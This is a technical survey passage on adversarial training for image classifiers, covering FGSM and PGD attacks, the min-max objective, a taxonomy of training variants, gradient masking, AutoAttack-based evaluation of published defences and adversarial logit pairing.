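# Adversarial training methods for image classifiers: changing the loss, the inputs, or the min-max components

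## The standard training loop and the three places to change it

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier not to be fooled by small malicious changes to an image. During training, an attack alters each image to mislead the current classifier, which then learns from the altered image with its correct label. Researchers first tried the idea in 2013, and a version from 2017 became the standard. Most later variants keep its loop and change one of three things: the loss that training minimises, the images and labels, or how the attack and the weight update run.

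### Adversarial examples and the threat model

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a network that correctly labels a picture x of a panda but mislabels a second picture x̃, although the distance ‖x − x̃‖ is so small that the two pictures look the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) first reported such images for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and they found one for every sample they tried in every network they studied.

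Random noise does far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to pixels that run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, yet about half still got the right label. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. The direction of the change therefore matters much more than its size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a simple reason in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose a classifier computes a score w·x from n pixels, and its weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who moves each pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, shifts the score by εmn. This shift grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

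A claim of robustness needs a threat model, which specifies what an attacker may change and what the attacker knows. Most work on adversarial training uses the l∞ threat model, in which the attacker may add any perturbation δ that changes no pixel value by more than ε, the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps between the darkest and brightest values. A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and can compute gradients, unlike a black-box attacker.

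*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) acknowledges that the l∞ box is only a stand-in for "looks the same to a person", and the box stops making sense when ε is large. The paper cites an earlier one that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey, so no classifier could truly reach that figure.

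Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a trained model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, and a better attack can only lower it, so researchers now report results under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks.

### FGSM, PGD and a two-pixel example

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. It computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

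$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the weights and y for the correct label. The formula approximates the loss near x as a linear function of the image. The formula is exact for a linear classifier with the logistic loss, and an example with two pixels is enough to show how it works.

Suppose a linear classifier has weights w = (2, −1) and no bias term, and predicts label +1 when the score w·x is positive. The image x = (0.5, 0.2) has label +1. Its score is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, and its logistic loss is log(1 + e^−0.8) = 0.371. An attacker can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.1. The loss rises as the score falls, so the attacker lowers the first pixel, whose weight is positive, and raises the second, whose weight is negative. The image becomes (0.4, 0.3), the score drops to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.474.

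No other perturbation inside the budget lowers the score more. The largest possible drop is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, written ε‖w‖₁, which is 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 here. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to write the worst-case loss in closed form. For label +1 and no bias, it is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x)), which again gives 0.474.

The example also shows two ways to measure the margin, the distance between an image and the decision boundary. The margin of x is 0.8 in classifier score. In l∞ input distance it is 0.8/3, or about 0.267, because the worst-case score reaches zero at that budget. At ε = 0.1 the classifier still labels the altered image (0.4, 0.3) correctly, so strictly it is not an adversarial example. Papers on training tend to use "adversarial example" for anything an attack returns, but "perturbed image" is safer when it isn't known whether the attack succeeded.

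In a deep network the gradient changes from point to point, and a single long step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes K smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any point outside the allowed box to the nearest point inside it. Under the l∞ norm, it clips each coordinate of δ to the interval from −ε to ε. In the two-pixel example with α = 0.05, two steps reach (0.4, 0.3). A third step would reach (0.35, 0.35), which is outside the box, so the projection returns it to (0.4, 0.3). PGD does no better than FGSM here because the sign of the gradient never changes. On neural networks it does much better, especially when it starts from a random point inside the box.

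PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To test how far short it falls, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, often far apart, but their final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find a much higher maximum than PGD, though they conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist. The conjecture is the practical reason to train against PGD, since it implies that a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks limited to perturbations of the same size.

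### The min-max problem and the loop that approximates it

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the perturbation that makes the loss largest for the current weights. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss small on average over images and labels. If that average is close to zero, no perturbation inside the budget can do much harm, whatever method the attacker uses to find it.

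The formula predates the 2017 work of Mądry and colleagues, who added the multi-step attack and evidence that it makes the problem tractable. *Recent Advances in Adversarial Training for Adversarial Robustness* (Bai, Luo and colleagues, 2021) traces the formula to work by Huang and colleagues in 2015 and to Shaham and colleagues, who framed it as robust optimisation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the same objective but solves it with less computation.

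In code, standard adversarial training comes down to four operations for each minibatch, the small group of images used for one weight update:

```
repeat for every minibatch:

  1  SAMPLE   images x with labels y
  2  ATTACK   δ = random point in [-ε, ε]
              repeat K times:
                  δ = δ + α · sign(gradient of loss(f(x + δ), y) in δ)
                  δ = clip(δ, -ε, ε)
  3  LOSS     L = cross-entropy(f(x + δ), y)
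  4  UPDATE   θ = θ - learning rate · (gradient of L in θ)
```

Implementations usually also clip x + δ to the valid range of pixel values. The usual classification loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network f gives to the correct label. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to start again each time an image is used. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each minibatch because the next pass over the data would bring a new random start.

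Earlier versions differed in lines 2 and 3. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a changing pool of adversarial examples into the MNIST training set, and what they hoped to improve was ordinary test error, which fell below 1.2% from 1.6% with weight decay alone. Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM in line 2 and averaged the clean and the perturbed loss in line 3. Error on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, which looked like real progress against attack. The CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues showed how much of that progress could depend on the test. They trained the same wide residual network in three ways with ε = 8/255, using seven PGD steps of size 2/255 for the third:

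| Images used in training | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD, 7 steps | Under PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM-perturbed | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-perturbed | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained network (middle row) was more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, but it classified no images correctly under a seven-step attack. Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the narrow range of perturbations that FGSM produces, which a network can learn to recognise without becoming robust to others. Training on PGD examples lowered clean accuracy by about eight points and raised accuracy under the strongest of these attacks from 3.5% to 45.8%.

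Network size also affected accuracy. A narrower network trained on PGD examples reached only 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy, and very small networks trained this way predicted a single class for every image.

The 45.8% figure is dated and makes a poor baseline. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) repeated seven-step PGD training with a different architecture, a cyclic learning rate and lower-precision arithmetic. The resulting model had 82.46% clean accuracy and 50.69% accuracy against a harder attack of 50 steps and ten restarts. A new method that beats 45.8% by four points may therefore be no better than standard adversarial training with a better schedule.

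Adversarial training takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each attack step needs a forward and a backward pass, and the weight update needs one more of each, so K attack steps mean about K + 1 forward-backward passes per update, where ordinary training needs one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that training on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes with ordinary training and 5,418 minutes with seven-step PGD, a factor of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, ordinary training took 811 minutes, compared with 2,053 for two steps and 5,157 for seven. These ratios are a little below the count of passes but close enough to it for planning. For adversarial training on the much larger ImageNet dataset, earlier teams had needed 53 GPUs in one case and 128 in another.

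### Why the gradient at the worst perturbation can train the weights

Line 4 treats δ as a constant. That needs some justification, because δ depends on the weights: change θ and the worst perturbation moves. Mądry and colleagues took their justification from Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s. Write g(θ, δ) for the loss on one image and φ(θ) for its maximum over all allowed δ. If g is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

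$$\nabla \varphi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta \, g(\theta, \delta^*)$$

So it is correct to find the worst perturbation first and then differentiate as though it were fixed. The curve φ never lies below the curve g(·, δ*), and the two touch at the current θ, so they have the same slope there if both are smooth.

The two-pixel classifier meets the conditions. With the perturbed image fixed at (0.4, 0.3), the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (−0.151, −0.113), and differentiating the closed-form worst-case loss gives the same result. One update with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (2.151, −0.887) and lowers the worst-case loss from 0.474 to 0.439.

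Deep networks don't fully satisfy any of the conditions. Many use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and create kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues disregard these kinks, arguing that training will practically never land exactly on one.

A more serious gap is that PGD returns a local maximum. They applied the theorem to a smaller region in which that local maximum is the highest point, so the update at least lowers the loss against perturbations in that region. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, say more cautiously that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that training works well in practice against the type of perturbation it used. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a suboptimal perturbation can yield a useless direction for updating the weights, or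 a zero gradient that stops the update.

Mądry and colleagues stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any perturbation that attains the maximum will lower the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false when several perturbations attain the maximum. Cevher gives a counterexample in the slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*. Let the loss be θδ, with δ anywhere between −1 and 1, so that the worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0, every δ attains the maximum. Picking δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, so the step moves θ below zero. This increases the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate, because |θ| was already at its minimum.

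The corollary's proof shows that φ rises along the chosen gradient, then wrongly concludes that φ must fall in the opposite direction. With several maximisers, the slope of φ in a given direction is the largest of the slopes that the individual maximisers give. The conclusion therefore holds where φ is smooth, but at a kink φ can rise in both directions. The two-pixel classifier has such a kink wherever a weight is zero, because its worst-case loss contains ε‖w‖₁.

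It is less clear how much this matters for real networks. Mądry and colleagues used restarts and found many distinct maxima with nearly equal losses, and Cevher's slides show the same pattern. The counterexample relies on exact ties, so it does not carry over directly to these near-ties. But a finite step can have much the same problem if it lowers the loss at one perturbation and another, almost as bad, becomes the new worst case.

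Latorre and colleagues proposed an update that accounts for several maximisers. On CIFAR-10, it raised robustness faster than PGD training early in training, but only for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales activations using minibatch statistics). They acknowledge that ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, and current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem is best taken as a reason to expect the loop to work, and the evidence that it does is the steady fall in adversarial loss that Mądry and colleagues observed during training.

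Another objection concerns the loss. Users care about the number of errors, but training uses cross-entropy, a smoother upper bound on that number. Minimizing the bound also limits the errors, but maximizing it, as the attack does, guarantees nothing about them, since the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy need not cause a mistake. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) conclude that the attack (line 2 of the loop) and the defence (line 3) should use different losses.

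### Sorting methods by the line they change

We can sort the variants by which line of the loop they change. A method that minimises a different quantity in line 3 makes an objective change. A method that uses new images or labels makes an input change, whether they come in at line 1 or the method alters them after the attack and before the update. A method that changes how the search in line 2 or the weight update in line 4 runs makes a min-max change.

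Some methods change two lines of the training loop for a single reason, and these count under the change that caused the other. *MMARD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares the inner and outer losses of several methods. Standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy for both. TRADES, a widely used variant, trains on the clean cross-entropy plus a term for the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions, which measures how far apart the two probability distributions are. Its attack maximises the same divergence. The attack changed because the objective did, so TRADES counts as an objective change.

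Three borderline cases are harder to classify under the rule. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) introduced friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD as soon as the current model misclassifies the image. This is a min-max change because the attack's goal, the labels and the loss stay the same. Feature scattering changes more than one line of the loop, since it gives the attack a new goal and also softens the labels. It fits best as an input change because the update receives image-label pairs that the search in the standard line 2 could not produce. Max-margin adversarial training (MMA) gives each image its own budget. These budgets resemble a change to the attack, but they serve a new objective, a larger margin, which the patent *System and method for max-margin adversarial training* (2023) defines as the distance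 from a training example to the decision boundary.

Another author could reasonably classify feature scattering as a min-max change. The rule is still useful for identifying which methods can be combined, because changes to different lines of the training loop seldom interfere with each other. For instance, Zhang, Xu and colleagues applied their early stopping to TRADES and to MART, a method that gives extra weight to misclassified images, without having to change either objective.

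Published surveys divide the field differently. Bai and colleagues group methods by the idea behind them, into adversarial regularisation, curriculum training (attacks that get harder as training goes on), ensembles of several models, adaptive budgets, semi-supervised or unsupervised training, efficient training, and a group for everything else. Friendly training falls under curriculum training, MMA under adaptive budgets, and feature scattering in the last group. This grouping shows what each method is for, which helps a reader with a particular problem, such as slow training or a shortage of labelled images. However, it obscures that curriculum methods and adaptive budgets often change the same few lines of code. The accuracy figures that Bai and colleagues collect can't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different networks, datasets and budgets, and from attacks that range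 from one step to a thousand.

*Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a general algorithm much like the loop above, with separate slots for the data, the starting perturbation, the labels, the attack, the losses and the optimiser. It then groups methods into data enhancement, network design and training configuration. Data enhancement includes extra photographs, image mixing and the attack itself, since all of them produce training images. Training configuration includes loss functions, label softening, weight perturbation and learning-rate schedules. This grouping is convenient for someone with a fixed attack who wants to know what else to tune, but not for someone who wants to know whether a gain came from a better objective or a better optimiser, because both fall under training configuration.

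The review *Adversarial Training Methods for Deep Learning* uses a third scheme, which groups methods by the attack that generates the training examples, such as FGSM, PGD or a generative model. This makes it easy to see which attack a model was trained against, but the PGD group needs six subdivisions because so much of the literature builds on PGD.

Zhao and colleagues draw attention to the network itself, f, which the four-line loop treats as given. Depth, activation functions, normalisation layers and dropout all affect robustness. Mądry and colleagues found that a wider network was more robust under the same training, and Shafahi and colleagues found that both a wider network and a larger minibatch raised robust accuracy. When a paper changes both the network and one line of the loop, readers cannot tell from its headline figure which change caused the result.

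## How to tell whether a robust accuracy figure can be trusted

A reported figure can also be too high because the attack used to measure it was too weak. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model labels correctly under every perturbation inside the budget. Computing this share exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench*, their paper on a public benchmark of robust models. In practice, researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still labels correctly. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that image, but a failed one may have missed an adversarial example that a better attack would find. The measured accuracy is therefore only an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

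Certification methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy, but it is often far too low to be informative. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) mention an MNIST network with a proven lower bound of 93.32% at ε = 0.3, close to the upper bound of 93.96% from their attacks. Most adversarially trained networks have no useful lower bound, so confidence in a figure depends on how hard someone has tried to lower it with attacks.

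### Gradient masking and its warning signs

Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient of the loss. Gradient masking occurs when adversarial examples exist but the gradient doesn't lead to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences from one conference that claimed white-box robustness, and found that seven relied on masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. They found no masking in the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

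They described three causes of masking and a remedy for each:

- A step that has no derivative, or a numerical error, makes the gradient wrong or missing. The attacker can run the real step forwards and use a smooth approximation of it when computing the gradient.
- Randomness at test time makes each gradient noisy. The attacker can average the gradient over many random draws, a technique called expectation over transformation (EOT).
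- A long chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode. The attacker can rewrite the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

Adversarial training can also cause unintended gradient masking, as happened with the FGSM-trained network of Mądry and colleagues. A test therefore needs to include attacks other than the one used in training.

Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, also recommend a convergence check, which supplies the last sign below:

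- A one-step attack lowers accuracy more than a multi-step attack. The multi-step attack has probably got stuck.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box attack, although the white-box attacker knows strictly more.
- Accuracy stays above zero when ε is unlimited, although no classifier can withstand such an attacker.
- A larger ε doesn't make the attack more successful, although every perturbation allowed at a small ε is also allowed at a larger one.
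- Random sampling inside the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- Doubling the number of steps, or adding restarts, keeps lowering the figure. The attack hasn't converged, and the reported number depends on when it stopped.

These signs can appear in models with no special defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found that two of the architectures it tested for classifying voting data gave zero gradients after training. On a third, the attack's success did not rise steadily with ε. The paper traces the problem to numerical instability in networks that often gave one class a probability of exactly 1.

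*Keep It Real* (2025) used a large ε to test defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. A 400-step PGD attack defeated all but one of them. When the researchers replaced the remaining defence's gradient with random noise, the attack did about as well as before. The real gradient was evidently no more useful to the attack than noise, which suggests gradient masking.

Any of these signs is a good reason to distrust a figure, but their absence proves little. *MemLoss* (2025) reports that extra attack steps and restarts lowered the model's robust accuracy only slightly, and concludes that the model is free of masking. The check shows that this attack had converged, but not that a different attack would fail too.

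In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) give a counterexample, a defence that adds learned noise inside the network and shows none of the five signs of gradient obfuscation. On 100 ImageNet classes at ε = 2/255, an adversarially trained network had 65.44% accuracy under ten-step PGD, and adding the noise raised this to 70.26%. When the attack averaged 25 noisy gradients at each step, accuracy with the noise fell to 62.70%, below the 65.44% measured without it.

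### AutoAttack and the scale of the scores

Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence. It counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail.

Its first part is Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. APGD adjusts the step size automatically, because a poor choice can make PGD look weaker than it is. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points, the first after 22 of its 100 steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

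Cross-entropy has a weakness that changing the step size cannot fix. Suppose a network gives three classes the scores (3, 2, 0) and the first class is correct. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is (−0.295, 0.259, 0.035), so an attack that follows it tries to lower the correct score and raise the others.

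Multiplying every score the network produces by 200 leaves the same class with the highest score for every image, so the network makes the same decisions and is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of the second class falls to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which the computer stores as zero because the smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵. The gradient becomes (0, 0, 0), PGD leaves the image unchanged, and the evaluation counts it as robust. A factor of only 20 also weakens the attack. The computer can still store the second class's probability, about 2 × 10⁻⁹, but it rounds the correct class's probability to 1, so the attack no longer has a gradient for lowering the correct score.

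AutoAttack's second part replaces cross-entropy with the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Logits are the scores before softmax:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} s_j - s_y}{s_{(1)} - s_{(3)}}$$

The numerator is the highest wrong score minus the correct one, and the denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the loss is (2 − 3)/(3 − 0) = −1/3. Multiplying the scores by 200 gives −200/600, which is still −1/3. The factor also cancels in the gradient, so the scaling does not affect the attack. The loss becomes positive only when the network misclassifies the image.

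Yu, Xu and colleagues measured the effect on real networks in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025). One CIFAR-10 model, trained with a method called neural level sets, had 81.30% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.12% under 100 steps of PGD with cross-entropy and 45.10% with the DLR loss. Rescaling the scores before every step while keeping cross-entropy lowered accuracy to 40.12%, close to the 39.77% under AutoAttack. The model and budget were the same each time, so the 39-point difference between the two cross-entropy results came from how the computer handled the loss. On the other CIFAR-10 models they tested at ε = 8/255, rescaling lowered the cross-entropy figure by only 0.6 to 3.2 points.

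AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss, which aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. This requires a small change to the denominator, because with the original one the loss would stay at −1 whenever the target was the third-highest class, and the attack would have no gradient to follow. On datasets other than MNIST, the targeted form gave a lower accuracy than the untargeted form in 35 of 36 comparisons, by as much as 12.5 points.

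The third part, the fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB), looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, using a linear approximation of the decision boundary. It uses the model's scores directly, without cross-entropy, and remains effective on some models with masked gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can find weaknesses in models whose gradients are useless. It tries random changes, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries to the model.

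Croce and Hein's results for four models show why the set needs all four. The k-winners-take-all model sets all but the largest activations in each layer to zero, so tiny changes to the image make its predictions jump. Figures are robust accuracy in per cent, with ε = 0.3 on MNIST and about 8/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Model | In original paper | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | AutoAttack |
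|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Standard adversarial training, MNIST | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |
| Neural level sets, CIFAR-10 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The AutoAttack figure is lower than any single attack's because different attacks fool different images. Across all the deterministic models in the study, the targeted DLR attack was the most dependable. Robust accuracy under it was never more than 12 points higher than under the best single attack. That gap reached 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square and 59 for FAB.

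### What happened when AutoAttack tested published defences

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers, most of them published at leading conferences. They used the original trained models where available and otherwise retrained them from the released code. They tested each model against the kind of attack and the budget for which its paper claimed robustness, and kept AutoAttack's settings the same for all models.

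Of 49 models without randomness, 48 had lower accuracy than their papers had reported. The exception differed by 0.03 points, and its original evaluation had used 180 restarts of a 200-step attack. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 models and thirty points for eight. For 46 of the 49, the main results allow a finer count:

| Drop from the published figure | Models |
|---|---|
| Under 5 points (including the exception) | 27 |
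| 5 to 10 points | 8 |
| Over 10 points | 11 |

The median drop among these 46 was 3.9 points, about as much as one might hope to gain from a new method. Roughly a quarter of the figures were badly wrong. Several defences presented as the best available proved much less robust than standard adversarial training. For nine models that use randomness, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each APGD step and left out FAB. Robust accuracy fell by more than ten points for seven of the nine.

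The comparison has two limits, though neither could explain drops of thirty points. Some of the original papers tested only part of the test set, so a small difference may partly reflect the choice of images. The sample also doesn't cover the whole field, because several research groups didn't reply or couldn't supply a model.

### When AutoAttack is not enough

An adaptive evaluation tests a defence with an attack designed specifically for it, using knowledge of how it works. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all of these defences had been published with an adaptive evaluation. Often the original team had reused an attack built for an earlier defence. Other evaluations maximised a loss that did not track whether the attack succeeded,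 so the attack could have failed even with a perfect optimiser.

Tramèr and colleagues kept their attacks simple. They looked for the one or two components of each defence that mattered, chose a loss that rises as the attack gets closer to success, and added complexity only when a simple attack failed. They also found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone. If a defence stops the attack in line 2 of the training loop from finding adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

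An evaluation needs more work when an attack without access to gradients beats the white-box attacks. On the k-winners-take-all model, Square Attack, which has no such access, beat them by more than ten points. When Croce and colleagues restarted Square Attack 30 times instead of running it once, accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the accuracy left by the white-box attacks by more than 0.2 points.

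*RobustBench* excludes three kinds of model because no standard attack tests them reliably: those whose gradients are generally zero, those with random components, and those that run an optimisation for each input at test time. A randomised defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere shows what can go wrong. It feeds noisy copies of an image at several resolutions into one network, then combines predictions from several layers by a rule that involves sorting. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, first tested the attack used in the original evaluation. They retrained the network's last layer so that an adversarial example was certain to exist near every image. The attack found one only 60% of the time, so it was too weak to support any claim. They then strengthened the attack in stages at ε = 8/255:

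| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% |
| PGD on a copy with plain averaging in place of the sorting rule, then transferred | 32.6% |
| The same, with gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% |

These figures come from only 100 test images, but the fall is far too large to be sampling error. An earlier version of the study had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget, which made the defence look weaker than it was. A robust accuracy figure is an upper bound only if every successful perturbation stays within the threat model. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate script.

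Defences that process each input before classifying it raise similar problems. One example is diffusion purification, which uses a generative model to clean the image. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarises 2025 work by Kassis and colleagues showing that this defence's robustness collapses when the attacker computes the gradient through the generative model correctly and takes enough samples to account for the model's randomness.

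Researchers disagree about how far adaptive attacks can be automated. Tramèr and colleagues hold that they can't be, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presents a tool that searches for combinations of known attack components. On 10 of 24 defences it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or better. Such a search is a useful second test, but an attack based on an idea outside those components may still break the defence.

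Most methods in the three families change only how the weights are trained, so they produce ordinary deterministic networks, the kind of model for which AutoAttack works best. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested recent networks of this kind in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (2026). On one CIFAR-10 model, the targeted DLR attack reduced accuracy to 67.29% in 1,938 seconds, while an untargeted attack reduced it to 67.44% in 275 seconds. The untargeted attack started with cross-entropy, went through a short stabilising stage, and then used the DLR loss. It is accurate enough for comparing versions during development.

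Even the best single loss sometimes overstates robust accuracy. On one network trained with MMA, the margin-based method, the best single loss that Yu and colleagues tried left 47.05% accuracy, whereas AutoAttack left 39.76%. Unverified code and unequal computing budgets can also bias a result before anyone compares defences. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a benchmark that ranks implementations of attacks under equal conditions.

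### A checklist for a reported figure

Robust accuracy figures can rank methods wrongly when they come from different attacks. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists 84.03% for TRADES and 63.10% for a method by Carmon and colleagues that uses unlabelled images. Both figures are for wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at almost the same ε, but they were measured with different attacks. When Croce and Hein tested both methods with AutoAttack, TRADES scored 53.08%, about six points below the other method's 59.53%. The 84.03% should have looked suspicious anyway, because it is almost as high as the clean accuracy of the TRADES model that Croce and Hein tested, which was 84.92%.

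Before comparing two figures, a reader should check the following:

- Norm and ε. One randomised CIFAR-10 model in Croce and Hein's study kept 48.0% at 4/255 but only 9.9% at 8/255.
- Dataset and number of test images. A method based on pre-training kept 54.9% on CIFAR-10 and 28.4% on CIFAR-100. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error from sampling is about five points with 100 images and half a point with 10,000.
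- Architecture. Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested two networks from the same CIFAR-10 training study. The one with 28 layers kept 67.3% under the targeted attack, and a wider one with 70 layers kept 70.7%.
- Extra data. *RobustBench* marks models trained on additional images because these give a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy.
- Attack, including its loss, steps, restarts and any departure from the standard version. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses an AutoAttack without FAB, with 40 steps instead of 100, on a quarter of the test images. Its models all face the same test, so they can be compared with one another, but not with models that faced the full version.
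- Checkpoint selection. Robust accuracy can fall late in training, so the best checkpoint and the last one may give quite different figures. If the researchers chose the best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test images, the figure is biased upwards.
- Number of seeds. Two training runs of the same method produce different networks, so a small gain needs a mean and spread over several runs. Repeating the attack on one trained network measures only the randomness of the attack and, if it has any, of the network.

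## Changing the objective: penalising disagreement between clean and perturbed predictions

Standard adversarial training computes its loss from the correct label and the network's prediction on the perturbed image, without using its prediction on the clean image. Several methods change line 3 of the loop by adding a penalty that grows with the difference between the two predictions. Adversarial logit pairing drew attention to the idea in 2018 but then failed under a longer attack. TRADES, published a year later, was much more robust.

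### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, argued that labels alone leave out useful information. Cross-entropy pushes a panda and its perturbed copy towards the same class, but no closer to each other than to any other panda. For a minibatch of m images, they therefore minimised

$$J + \frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert z(x_i) - z(\tilde{x}_i)\rVert^2$$

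Here z stands for the logits, x̃ for the perturbed copy of x, and J for the cross-entropy on both clean and perturbed images. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In the two-pixel example, the clean score is 0.8 and the perturbed score is 0.5, so the squared difference is 0.09. Halving every score would cut it to 0.0225 without changing any decision. The network can therefore lower the penalty just by producing smaller scores, although this raises the cross-entropy loss on correctly classified images.

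The team tried pairing the logits of random clean images, with Gaussian noise on the inputs but no adversarial examples. This gave high measured robustness on MNIST and on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. They suspected that the network was learning to produce small logits, and found that penalising logit size directly worked even better on MNIST. Small logits can make a gradient attack fail just as large ones can, so there was reason to doubt the measured robustness.

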